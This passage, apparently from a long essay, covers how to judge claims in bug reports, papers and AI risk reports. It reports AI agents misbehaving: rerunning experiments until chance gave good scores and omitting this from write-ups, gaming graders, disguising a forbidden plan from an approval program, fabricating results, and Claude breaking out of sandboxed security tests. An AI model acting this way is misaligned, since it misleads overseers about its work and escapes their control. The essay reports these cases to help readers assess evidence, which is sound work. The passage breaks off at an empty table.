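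| Work out whether an attacker could cause the problem and what they would gain | Hours to days | The flaw is not a vulnerability |

The last time is Stenberg's figure for assessing one issue. The others are rough guesses for somebody who knows the code well.

Starting with the quickest check makes sense even though it misses most bad reports. At the rates above, searching 100 reports takes 100 minutes and removes about 25 unsound ones. If each of those would have taken half an hour to build and run, the maintainer saves more than 12 hours. The search wrongly discards about one sound report for every 600 received.

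The "ngtcp2" in the function's name refers to a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so a maintainer has to search that library as well as curl's own code. The register contents are hardly worth reading, because real values change from one run to the next and an invented value looks much like a real one.

The report's subject would not have exposed it, because in June 2026 curl published *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), a real vulnerability that also involves dependencies between streams, though in HTTP/2. If a program sets up such a dependency, resets curl's record of the connection and then discards that record, curl uses memory that it has already freed. The advisory names the option and the two functions involved, which anyone can look up in curl's documentation. Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, shows the fault when the program runs.

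A maintainer can also test reporters by asking about the flaw they submitted. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) told Axios that many reporters now lack the knowledge to answer such questions (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). The best questions require the reporter to run something, since a chatbot can answer most others fluently.

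Searching the code and public records will not catch every bad report. Developers often fix a vulnerability without announcing it, and Ding and colleagues warn that a language model may have learned from such a fix and can present the old flaw as a new discovery. The function in the report exists, and no public record contradicts the claim. Running the proof of concept on the current version would show that the flaw is no longer there.

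### Invented references

References are usually the easiest details to check in a research paper. A language model can make up a reference by combining plausible authors, a plausible title and a real journal. An editor can detect this by following the DOI, a permanent identifier that most journal articles have, then searching for the exact title and comparing the authors and year. This takes a minute or two per reference, and software can do it for a whole bibliography.

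In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-text detection software, announced that it had checked the 4,841 accepted papers it could obtain from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It confirmed about 100 invented references in 51 of the papers (1.1%). Reviewers had read all of those 51 papers without getting the invented references removed.

GPTZero's tool flags any reference that it can't find online. This catches nearly all invented references, but it also catches real works that are hard to find, such as old book chapters. If a tool wrongly flagged just 1% of genuine references, an honest paper with 50 of them would have a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. Among 1,000 papers of that length, 11 of which contained invented references, about 390 honest papers would also be flagged. Someone therefore has to check each flagged reference before accusing anyone.

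The tool can also miss a more serious fault, a citation to a real paper that does not support the sentence citing it. Checking for this requires reading the paper.

Conferences and preprint servers have begun to punish invented references. ICLR warned authors that such references could get a paper rejected from its 2026 conference, and arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who clearly had not checked what a model wrote for them. These penalties are a reasonable deterrent to carelessness, because an author can check a reference as easily as an editor can.

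A report of a vulnerability in a function that doesn't exist must be wrong, but it is less clear what an invented reference shows about a paper's findings. An experiment can be sound even if its author let a chatbot fill in the bibliography, and the NeurIPS organisers made a similar point about the 1.1%. To measure the likelihood ratio, researchers would have to recheck the results of papers with and without invented references.

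The philosopher Carole Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, describes how easily people skip this step. Somebody designs a measure for one narrow purpose, others describe it more abstractly, and it then seems to suit purposes nobody has tested it for. Journal impact factors, for example, began as a way to help librarians choose journals to buy and later became a way to judge researchers. The same could happen to reference checkers if editors started to treat a clean bibliography as a sign of reliable research. Authors can run the same software before they submit, so a clean bibliography may soon show only that they ran it.

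### What running a proof of concept establishes

A proof of concept is a much stronger test because it reproduces the behaviour itself. OpenSSF tells people who use AI to find flaws that supplying a proof of concept and a patch matters more than ever (*Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026)). GitHub's bug bounty asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the problem with supporting evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. GitHub's *Raising the bar* gives screenshots and terminal output as examples of that evidence. A chatbot can invent terminal output, so the steps are more useful to a maintainer than the output.

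A successful run shows that certain steps produce a certain result on a certain system, but not that they would do so on a system nobody had prepared for the purpose.

This difference mattered after 3 December 2025, when React2Shell became public. This flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. Supposed proofs of concept, many of them apparently AI-generated, spread before anyone had published a genuine one. Lachlan Davidson, who discovered the flaw, warned that many did not demonstrate it. Those worked only if a site's developers had deliberately given visitors access to dangerous functions, such as one that runs system commands. Such a site would be open to attack even without React2Shell.

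Somebody who built a test site to match the instructions in one of these fakes would see an attack succeed but learn nothing about the real flaw. An administrator who ran the fake's code against an ordinary site would see it fail and might wrongly conclude that the site was safe.

One supposed exploit for curl's HTTP/3 code has the same defect in a more obvious form. To reproduce it, the user must edit curl's source so that curl itself inserts a malicious cookie into a server's reply, then recompile it and connect to a site such as google.com. The cookie appears only because of the edit. A maintainer can catch this in a minute by looking for any step that changes the program under test.

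Some proofs of concept contain malware that targets the people who run them. In July 2023 the security company Uptycs found one on GitHub that was presented as an exploit for a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but installed a backdoor on the user's computer. Maintainers can protect themselves by running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, though this adds some time to each report.

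### A real bug that is not a vulnerability

Even a genuine proof of concept that works on an unmodified program may not show a vulnerability. Stenberg lists "arbitrary file read via file://" in his FOSDEM slides among the foolish reports that curl receives from both people and AI. When a user gives curl an address that starts with file://, curl correctly prints the file at that location on the user's own computer. Anyone can reproduce this in seconds, but it isn't a vulnerability, because a user who can run that command could already read the file.

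To show that a bug is a vulnerability, a reporter has to demonstrate that it gives an attacker something they did not already have. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) shows how the number of findings can shrink at this step. Researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system to scan the Linux kernel and sent its developers 59 bug reports, which led to 38 merged fixes and 33 entries in the CVE catalogue. For eight flaws, the researchers demonstrated an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

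The eight are the best supported, but the other 51 may still be dangerous. Exploits are difficult to build, and the researchers may not have tried to build one for every bug. The 33 catalogue entries are also a poor measure of danger, because the kernel's developers assign an entry to almost any fix that might affect security.

### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

All these checks still take maintainers' time. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, doubts in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that outside reporters can do much about this. Valsorda points out that maintainers can run the same models as everyone else, but they lack the time to work out which findings are real, and a stranger's assurances don't help with that. So going through an inbox of reports is about as productive as going through a model's raw output.

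That raw output contains a lot of speculation. CyberScoop reports that Cloudflare's chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, considers this a reasonable bias in a tool for exploring code but a "ruinous one for a triage queue".

In November 2026 GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, published the results of a pilot in which people with an established relationship to six open-source projects checked findings before the projects received them. GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes how these people reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, all of which had received support from a GitHub fund for open-source security.

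The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), gives the steps:

1. MAI Cyber, a Microsoft model built for security work, scanned the code.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers from FORGE Lab tested by hand whether the remaining problems were real, and worked out how to fix them.
4. The team sent the surviving findings to the maintainers in private, with the suggested fixes.

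By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in a new release. Fifty-five is best treated as a minimum for the number of real defects, because maintainers may not yet have dealt with the other 44. The number of fixes also doesn't show how many defects were vulnerabilities, and few of the defects in OSS Scanner's batch at curl were vulnerabilities.

The checking took about two days per project. If that means two days of one person's time, the researchers spent roughly an hour on each report they sent. If all seven worked for two days on every project, they spent nearly seven hours per report. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding an ordinary report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. By that measure, even on the lower estimate, the researchers spent at least as much time on each report as they saved the maintainer in reading.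 But the maintainers also never had to read thousands of other findings, and many maintainers are volunteers, while Microsoft pays its researchers.

Trail of Bits' *Issues found* allows a rough comparison with the pilot. The security company's larger initiative has reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Projects have merged fixes for 466 of them (23%), well below the pilot's 56%, and fixes for another 213 are still open. Microsoft's suggested fixes may explain some of the gap, but Trail of Bits also supplies patches, and its total includes reports that maintainers closed during triage. A fairer test would send the same findings to similar projects, with suggested fixes for only half of them.

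A Netty maintainer told the organisers that the bottleneck is now the limited time maintainers have to fix vulnerabilities, rather than finding them. If so, even perfect filtering would leave the projects with more real flaws than their maintainers can fix.

### A counterexample anyone can check

Some claims are so easy to check in full that there is no reason to look at their source. For example, on 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

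The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, nearby inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that inputs far apart must then give different outputs too, so the map can be reversed.

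The mathematician Terence Tao sets out the counterexample on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns three numbers x, y and z into

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can recover the input from the output. For the second input, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then

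F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The remaining check is that the determinant is never zero. It equals −2 everywhere, and even a spot check is very strong evidence of this because the determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it were not always −2, then by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, choosing x, y and z at random from the whole numbers up to a million would give −2 with a probability of at most 18 in a million. Passing this test is therefore almost as informative as failing it, which is not true of checking that a function named in a bug report exists.

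Readers can also check the whole calculation instead of a sample. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a short program that does this. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Tao calls the verification extremely quick.

Finding the map was far harder. Multiplying out the determinant of a map like this could leave more than 1,300 terms besides the constant, and every one of them has to cancel. Tao therefore thinks that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. (His post gives the number of terms as 1,299, although the formula beside it comes to 1,329. Nothing else depends on the slip, so it is no reason to distrust the explanation.)

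Someone relying on provenance signals could easily have ignored the discovery. Alpöge works for the company that sells the model, and he announced the result in a post on X that read "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx" (quoted in a Monash Lens headline). But his employer and the tone of his post don't matter once someone has done the calculation, because it gives the same result whoever does it.

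Asking a source that seemed knowledgeable could also have misled people. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the conjecture was still open, presumably because its training data predated the announcement.

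## AI-written safety research and safety reports by interested parties

Hardly any findings in AI safety are as easy to check as the Jacobian counterexample. A typical finding is that some training method makes models less deceptive, or that a company's newest model is unlikely to sabotage its work. Curl's maintainers usually judge a vulnerability report within days, but nobody has that job for safety research, and researchers seldom repeat one another's experiments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify.

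A safety paper may come from an AI agent, an unknown amateur, or the company that built the model. Curl's maintainers can ignore who sent a security report because they can run the code, but readers of a safety paper often have only the author's account of what happened in the experiments.

### Write-ups that leave out the bad news

The research group Epoch AI has tested how far an AI agent's claims can be trusted. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were asked to invent a new way of training language models. Their results were compared with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

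Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training considerably. Comparing the methods after similar training times and counting only the permitted part of Sol's reduced the figure to 15%.

The agents' write-ups gave a better impression of the work than the transcripts did. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly, and only for some measurements, while Sol's did not mention them.

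Repeating runs can quickly make a useless method look good if its measured score varies randomly from run to run.

| Runs of a useless method | Average best score, in standard deviations above the true one | Chance that at least one run passes a 5% significance test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 92% |
| 150 | 2.6 | over 99.9% |

A reader who sees only the best run can't tell which row it came from.

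The agents also wrote at length about mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so the kind of spot check that exposes an invented function name would have found nothing wrong. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO, which was probably in its training data. It did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the provided code for that name.

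### Two papers that their judges rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no score to beat. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

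The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial, gave up on them within hours, and presented the failures as findings. After a few signals inside the tabular model failed to reveal a change in the data, the agent concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

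Some surface features would have revealed that the papers were AI-written. Both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and the personas paper had 16 references and no figures in its main text, compared with 52 references and 15 figures in the original. These are poor signals because another agent could add figures and references in minutes. The papers failed because of faults in their choice of data and their reasoning.

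The agents also had AI tools review their drafts. The tools found many of the same faults as the human graders, but listed the worst among many minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, while a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting some early drafts. Both agents cited the outside tool's verdict in their final reports. A favourable AI review attached to a paper is therefore weak evidence unless the author also shows the unfavourable ones.

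Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments when they went through the logs. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases a subagent made up or misrepresented results, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check, caught all five. The difference may be that Epoch's agents had a number to beat and could raise their own result by rerunning experiments, though neither experiment tests that explanation.

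Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they disclose this. However, a repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but tested them on Epoch's own work tasks, not on research papers.

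### Alignment problems that come with a score

Agents have done much better on alignment questions where a computer can grade the answer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. They measured

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score),

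where the best possible score is what the student reaches when trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The 0.97 is a real result on that test, but the agents could submit answers for grading as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model and kept the one that scored highest by luck. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but a second one failed on coding. When the team tried another of the top methods on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was within the range of chance.

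Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose model did the work, so they had some interest in its success. They reported the tricks and the disappointing production test, which readers would not otherwise know about.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later experiment with stronger safeguards. Teams of agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. A separate program graded their work, and the agents never saw one of the tests. On that hidden test, the top-ranked method for each of the ten behaviours improved on the untrained model.

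The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and no chance to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

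They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that had to approve it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspicious attempts. It could have missed tricks that it does not recognise as cheating, so the true share may be higher.

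In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for research as a whole. They expect undetected errors wherever people can't easily judge the work, whoever does it, but think that errors by AI agents will be harder to find. Agents share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and they may produce far more studies than anyone can compare. Suppose each of five studies has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, most of the studies will be wrong only 6% of the time. If all five make the same mistake or none does, that figure rises to 20%, and the studies will all agree when they are wrong. Goldman's point about agreement between experts who copy each other applies here too, although these agents need not have read one another's work.

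### What venues ask of AI-written work

Much alignment research first appears on LessWrong, a discussion site that set rules for AI-written posts in March 2025 after newcomers began submitting many of them. Under the rules, authors who use a model's help should spend at least a minute on every 50 words (an hour for a 3,000-word post), leave out anything they haven't verified, and avoid the stock style of a chatbot. Moderators can't observe the time spent or the verification, so in practice they have to judge by style, and they are stricter with new accounts. The Alignment Forum, a smaller site with the same managers, relies on track records instead. Only approved members can post there directly, though moderators can promote other people's posts from LessWrong.

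In October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, because chatbots had made such papers easy to produce. The rule matters for AI safety because many papers in the field argue about risk rather than report experiments. In January 2026, arXiv also stopped treating a university email address as sufficient for first-time submitters, who now needed to have authored an earlier arXiv paper or to get an endorsement from an established author.

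Nobody reassesses rejected essays, so moderators have little chance of learning how many sound ones they turn away. An amateur with a correct argument, weak English and no academic contacts could fail all these rules.

Conferences mostly rely on authors to be honest about their use of AI. ICLR required authors to disclose substantial use of language models for its 2026 meeting and threatened to reject papers that concealed it. Curl's experience with a similar question on its reporting form suggests that few people will disclose AI use if it could count against them.

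Conference acceptance is a noisy signal. Kirgis and colleagues summarise two experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures imply that a paper rejected by one committee had about a 17% chance of being accepted by the other. Acceptance is therefore informative, but mostly about what other reviewers would think, and NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line.

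Developers can also submit many generated papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. When the company Sakana tested its AI Scientist-v2 in 2025, it disclosed that it had submitted three papers in total to an ICLR workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold and was then withdrawn, as agreed in advance.

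### The 80% ransomware figure

A human author with a famous employer can be just as unreliable. In April 2025, the cybersecurity research group at MIT's business school published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It said in its subtitle that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The trade press repeated the number, and in September *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) reported that it came from 2,800 incidents and was "based on comprehensive, real-world data".

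Security specialists who track ransomware groups then read the method and could not tell how the researchers had decided that an attack involved AI, according to Techzine. It also reports that the paper cited malware projects that had been inactive for years. Kevin Beaumont, one of the specialists, pointed out that the paper counted Emotet, long-defunct malware, as driven by AI and cited US government reports that never mentioned AI. Marcus Hutchins, another specialist, objected that an attack seemed to count if the group behind it was known to use AI for anything. By that definition, all 300 attacks by a gang would count as AI-driven if the gang had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note.

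According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the business school withdrew the paper after this criticism. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

MIT's name did the most damage here, since few journalists would have repeated the figure from a vendor's own website. But the title page also named the vendor, Safe Security, which sells protection against such attacks and employed two of the four authors. Beaumont added that the lead author sat on the company's advisory board, which he said the paper did not disclose. The affiliations on the title page alone should have led readers to spend a few minutes checking the method section for how anyone knew that AI was involved.

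The withdrawal shows that the paper provided no good evidence for any figure for the share of attacks that use AI, but it does not establish the true share. The error stood for months despite the university's reputation, until outsiders who had followed the same groups in their daily work corrected it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies have a stronger interest in their conclusions than any co-author from a vendor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a series of numbered claims that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend). Two of these claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, and Claude is among the models being assessed.

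METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They judged the risk low mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so their conclusion should not be assumed to hold for the next model.

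Access mattered even in this fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that a careful outsider could not have reached from the public version.

Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Readers still have to trust METR about this, and they would never have heard of a review that Anthropic had blocked.

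Two other reviews, both by METR, fit the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, and expected the company to revise it. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

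In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that accountants must meet.

These are good reasons to discount METR's approval, but they make its criticism more persuasive. Suppose a friendly reviewer criticises 40% of poorly supported reports and 10% of well-supported ones, and approves the rest. Criticism then multiplies the odds that a report is poorly supported by 4, while approval multiplies the odds that it is well supported by only 1.5. METR's complaints about the evidence therefore deserve more weight than its agreement that the risk is low.

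Giving outsiders access to records can also help before they have read anything, because preparing the records can expose gaps in a company's own search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, presumably honestly, but had missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Staff found that set in August while assembling records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

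### Records a stranger could check

In most of these cases the finished document looked better than the work behind it, and people found the faults by reading something else.

| Record | What it can expose | How an author could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An experiment that differs from its description | Publish code that did not produce the results |
| Log of every run, including discarded ones | A lucky result picked from many | Leave runs out, or invent a log |
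| Agent transcripts | Unacknowledged sources, or tricks the agent knew were tricks | Publish a selection |
| Plan registered in advance | A hypothesis chosen after seeing the results | Register several plans and show one |

Some researchers already keep such records. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, without results, before training began. The system then froze the text, and a second program rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper or the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions from twelve collaborators before their experiment. Afterwards, they released the reviews, code and logs, but withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the question whose original paper was still unpublished.

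Scientists rarely publish their failures, partly because keeping a full record used to be tedious. Wen and colleagues point out that AI agents record every dead end by default, so an honest author gives up little by sharing the record. A dishonest author has to fabricate one that is consistent with the code and the results. That is harder than improving the prose, but the invented debugger session sent to curl shows that a language model can also produce convincing technical output.

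The holder of a record therefore matters as much as its contents. Wen and colleagues stored important logs where the agents could not delete them. A lone author could do something similar by depositing the plan with an independent archive before starting and by publishing the cloud provider's bill. If a paper describes three runs of ten hours each and the bill shows 3,000 hours, a reader can ask about the difference.

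An outside reader can check for cheating without reading the whole log. If 39 of 1,601 attempts involve cheating, as in Chen and colleagues' study, a random sample of 30 has a 52% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 has a 92% chance. But the reader has to choose the sample and be able to recognise cheating. Rerunning a few of the sampled experiments would also show whether the log is real.

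## Combining signals and setting entry rules

A reviewer usually has several weak signals about each claim and too little time to check every claim. Suppose a maintainer receives 100 vulnerability reports a month, of which 15 are valid, and has time to check 40. Checking 40 at random would find 6 valid reports on average, so a method for choosing which reports to check is useful only if it finds more than 6 on average.

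### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Before the maintainer checks any signals, the odds that a report is unsound are 85 to 15, or 5.7 to 1. A flag from a signal that catches 80% of unsound reports and 10% of sound ones multiplies those odds by 8, to 45 to 1. A second flag with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise them to 136 to 1. The chance that the report is sound falls from 15% to 2.2% after the first flag and to 0.7% after the second.

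This is correct only if the second ratio was measured on reports that the first signal had already flagged:

odds after flags A and B = prior odds × ratio of A × ratio of B among reports that A flags.

Reviewers rarely know that last number, so they tend to use B's ordinary ratio instead. Suppose A is an apology in the opening line, B is three bullet points in every paragraph, and each flags 80% of unsound reports and 10% of sound ones. Each ratio is then 8, and multiplying them gives 64. But both habits come from the same chatbots, so a sound report with one usually has the other. If, among the reports A has flagged, B flags 95% of the unsound ones and 80% of the sound ones, B adds a factor of only 1.19, and the combined ratio is 9.5. A maintainer who used 64 would put the chance that a twice-flagged report is sound at 0.3%, when it is 1.8%. Goldman's formula for experts who repeat one another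 has the same structure.

Measuring the true ratio requires many sound reports that have both flags. This queue contains 1.2 of them per 100 reports, so a project that receives one report a day would need nearly seven years to collect 30, and the signals would have changed long before then.

### Counting points instead

A simpler method gives each flag one point and treats a report as suspicious above some total, as in Sabel and colleagues' rule for fake papers. Suppose three independent signals each flag 60% of unsound reports and 20% of sound ones, a ratio of 3. Requiring at least two flags catches 65% of unsound reports and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, a ratio of 6.2. Three mediocre signals can therefore do almost as well as a single good one. But if all three always flag the same reports, the ratio stays at 3.

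Tallying flags approximates multiplying their ratios, which is equivalent to adding the ratios' logarithms. A flag with a ratio of 8 therefore deserves three times as many points as a flag with a ratio of 2. Equal points work nearly as well when the signals are about equally strong, and the maintainer doesn't have to estimate weights from a handful of cases. They work badly when one signal is far stronger than the rest. In the earlier example, naming a function that does not exist had a ratio of 30, and a tidy layout shouldn't offset that. It makes more sense to act on such a check alone and tally the weaker signals.

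A tally still double-counts, because two stylistic traits of the same chatbot earn two points. Maintainers can limit this by allowing one point for style, however many traits they notice, and one for the reporter's record.

### When a report is worth checking

A maintainer should check a report when

p × V > c,

where p is the probability that it is sound, V is the value of catching the flaw, and c is the cost of checking, in the same units as V. If a check takes an hour, an unflagged report with a 44% chance of being sound is worth opening when the flaw would be worth more than 2.3 hours of work. A flagged report with a 2.2% chance needs a flaw worth 46 hours. The double-counting mistake above would raise the requirement for a twice-flagged report from 55 hours to 364, so the maintainer would discard reports of quite serious flaws.

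When more reports pass this test than the maintainer has time to check, the best order is from highest to lowest p × V ÷ c. An unflagged report of a trivial flaw worth 4 hours, which takes one hour to check, scores 1.8. A flagged report of a flaw worth 400 hours, which takes two hours to check, scores 4.3 and should come first.

The maintainer has to estimate V independently of how alarming the report sounds, for example from the part of the program the flaw would affect. Otherwise, anyone could reach the front of the queue by claiming that an attacker can take over the computer.

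### The same queue after imitation

Suppose all flaws are equally valuable and all checks take equally long. The signal with a ratio of 8 flags 68 of the 85 unsound reports and, on average, 1.5 of the 15 sound ones. That leaves 30.5 unflagged reports, of which 13.5 are sound. The maintainer checks all of these and uses the remaining 9.5 checks on a random sample of flagged reports, which adds about 0.2 sound ones. The maintainer therefore finds about 13.7 sound reports, compared with 6 if all 40 checks were random.

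Then people who write unsound reports learn to avoid the flag, and its sensitivity falls to 30%. Now 73 reports go unflagged, still including 13.5 sound ones, and checking 40 of the 73 finds about 7.4 of the sound reports.

The maintainer no longer has any spare checks and may be tempted to drop the random sample. Reserving five checks for it would reduce the number of sound reports found from 7.4 to about 6.8, but it would let the maintainer keep comparing flagged and unflagged reports. While the signal worked, the odds of being sound were 36 times as high for unflagged reports as for flagged ones. After the imitation, they are only 3.9 times as high. This comparison doesn't depend on how many sound reports arrive, but it requires checking some flagged reports.

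The sample matters even more when sound reports start to trigger the flag, as happened with AI-written prose at curl. The table compares this case with a month in which the signal works as before but half the good reporters have left.

| | Signal works | Unsound reports avoid the flag | 60% of sound reports trigger the flag | Only 7.3 reports are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged | 69.5 | 27 | 77 | 75 |
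| Sound share of unflagged | 44% | 18% | 26% | 26% |
| Sound share of flagged | 2.2% | 5.6% | 12% | 1% |

A maintainer who never opens a flagged report can't tell which of the last two columns applies, and may conclude that people have stopped sending good reports when nine have been discarded. With 77 reports flagged, the maintainer has 17 spare checks. Used on flagged reports, these would find about two sound reports a month, compared with about one every seven months in the last column.

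Smaller changes take longer to detect. Even after sensitivity falls to 30%, checking five flagged reports a month would turn up a sound one only about every four months. The sample also has to be random, because checking only the flagged reports that look promising gives no information about the others.

### Rules that move the cost to the sender

Even with better sorting, reviewers still have to spend time on every bad report. Cohen argues in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that this was tolerable when inventing a doubtful attack took more work than refuting it. Now people can send large numbers of reports that each have perhaps a 1% chance of being right. Projects have responded with rules that make sending a report less rewarding or more expensive, or that exclude some senders.

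| Rule | Measured effect | Whom it shuts out | How senders get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
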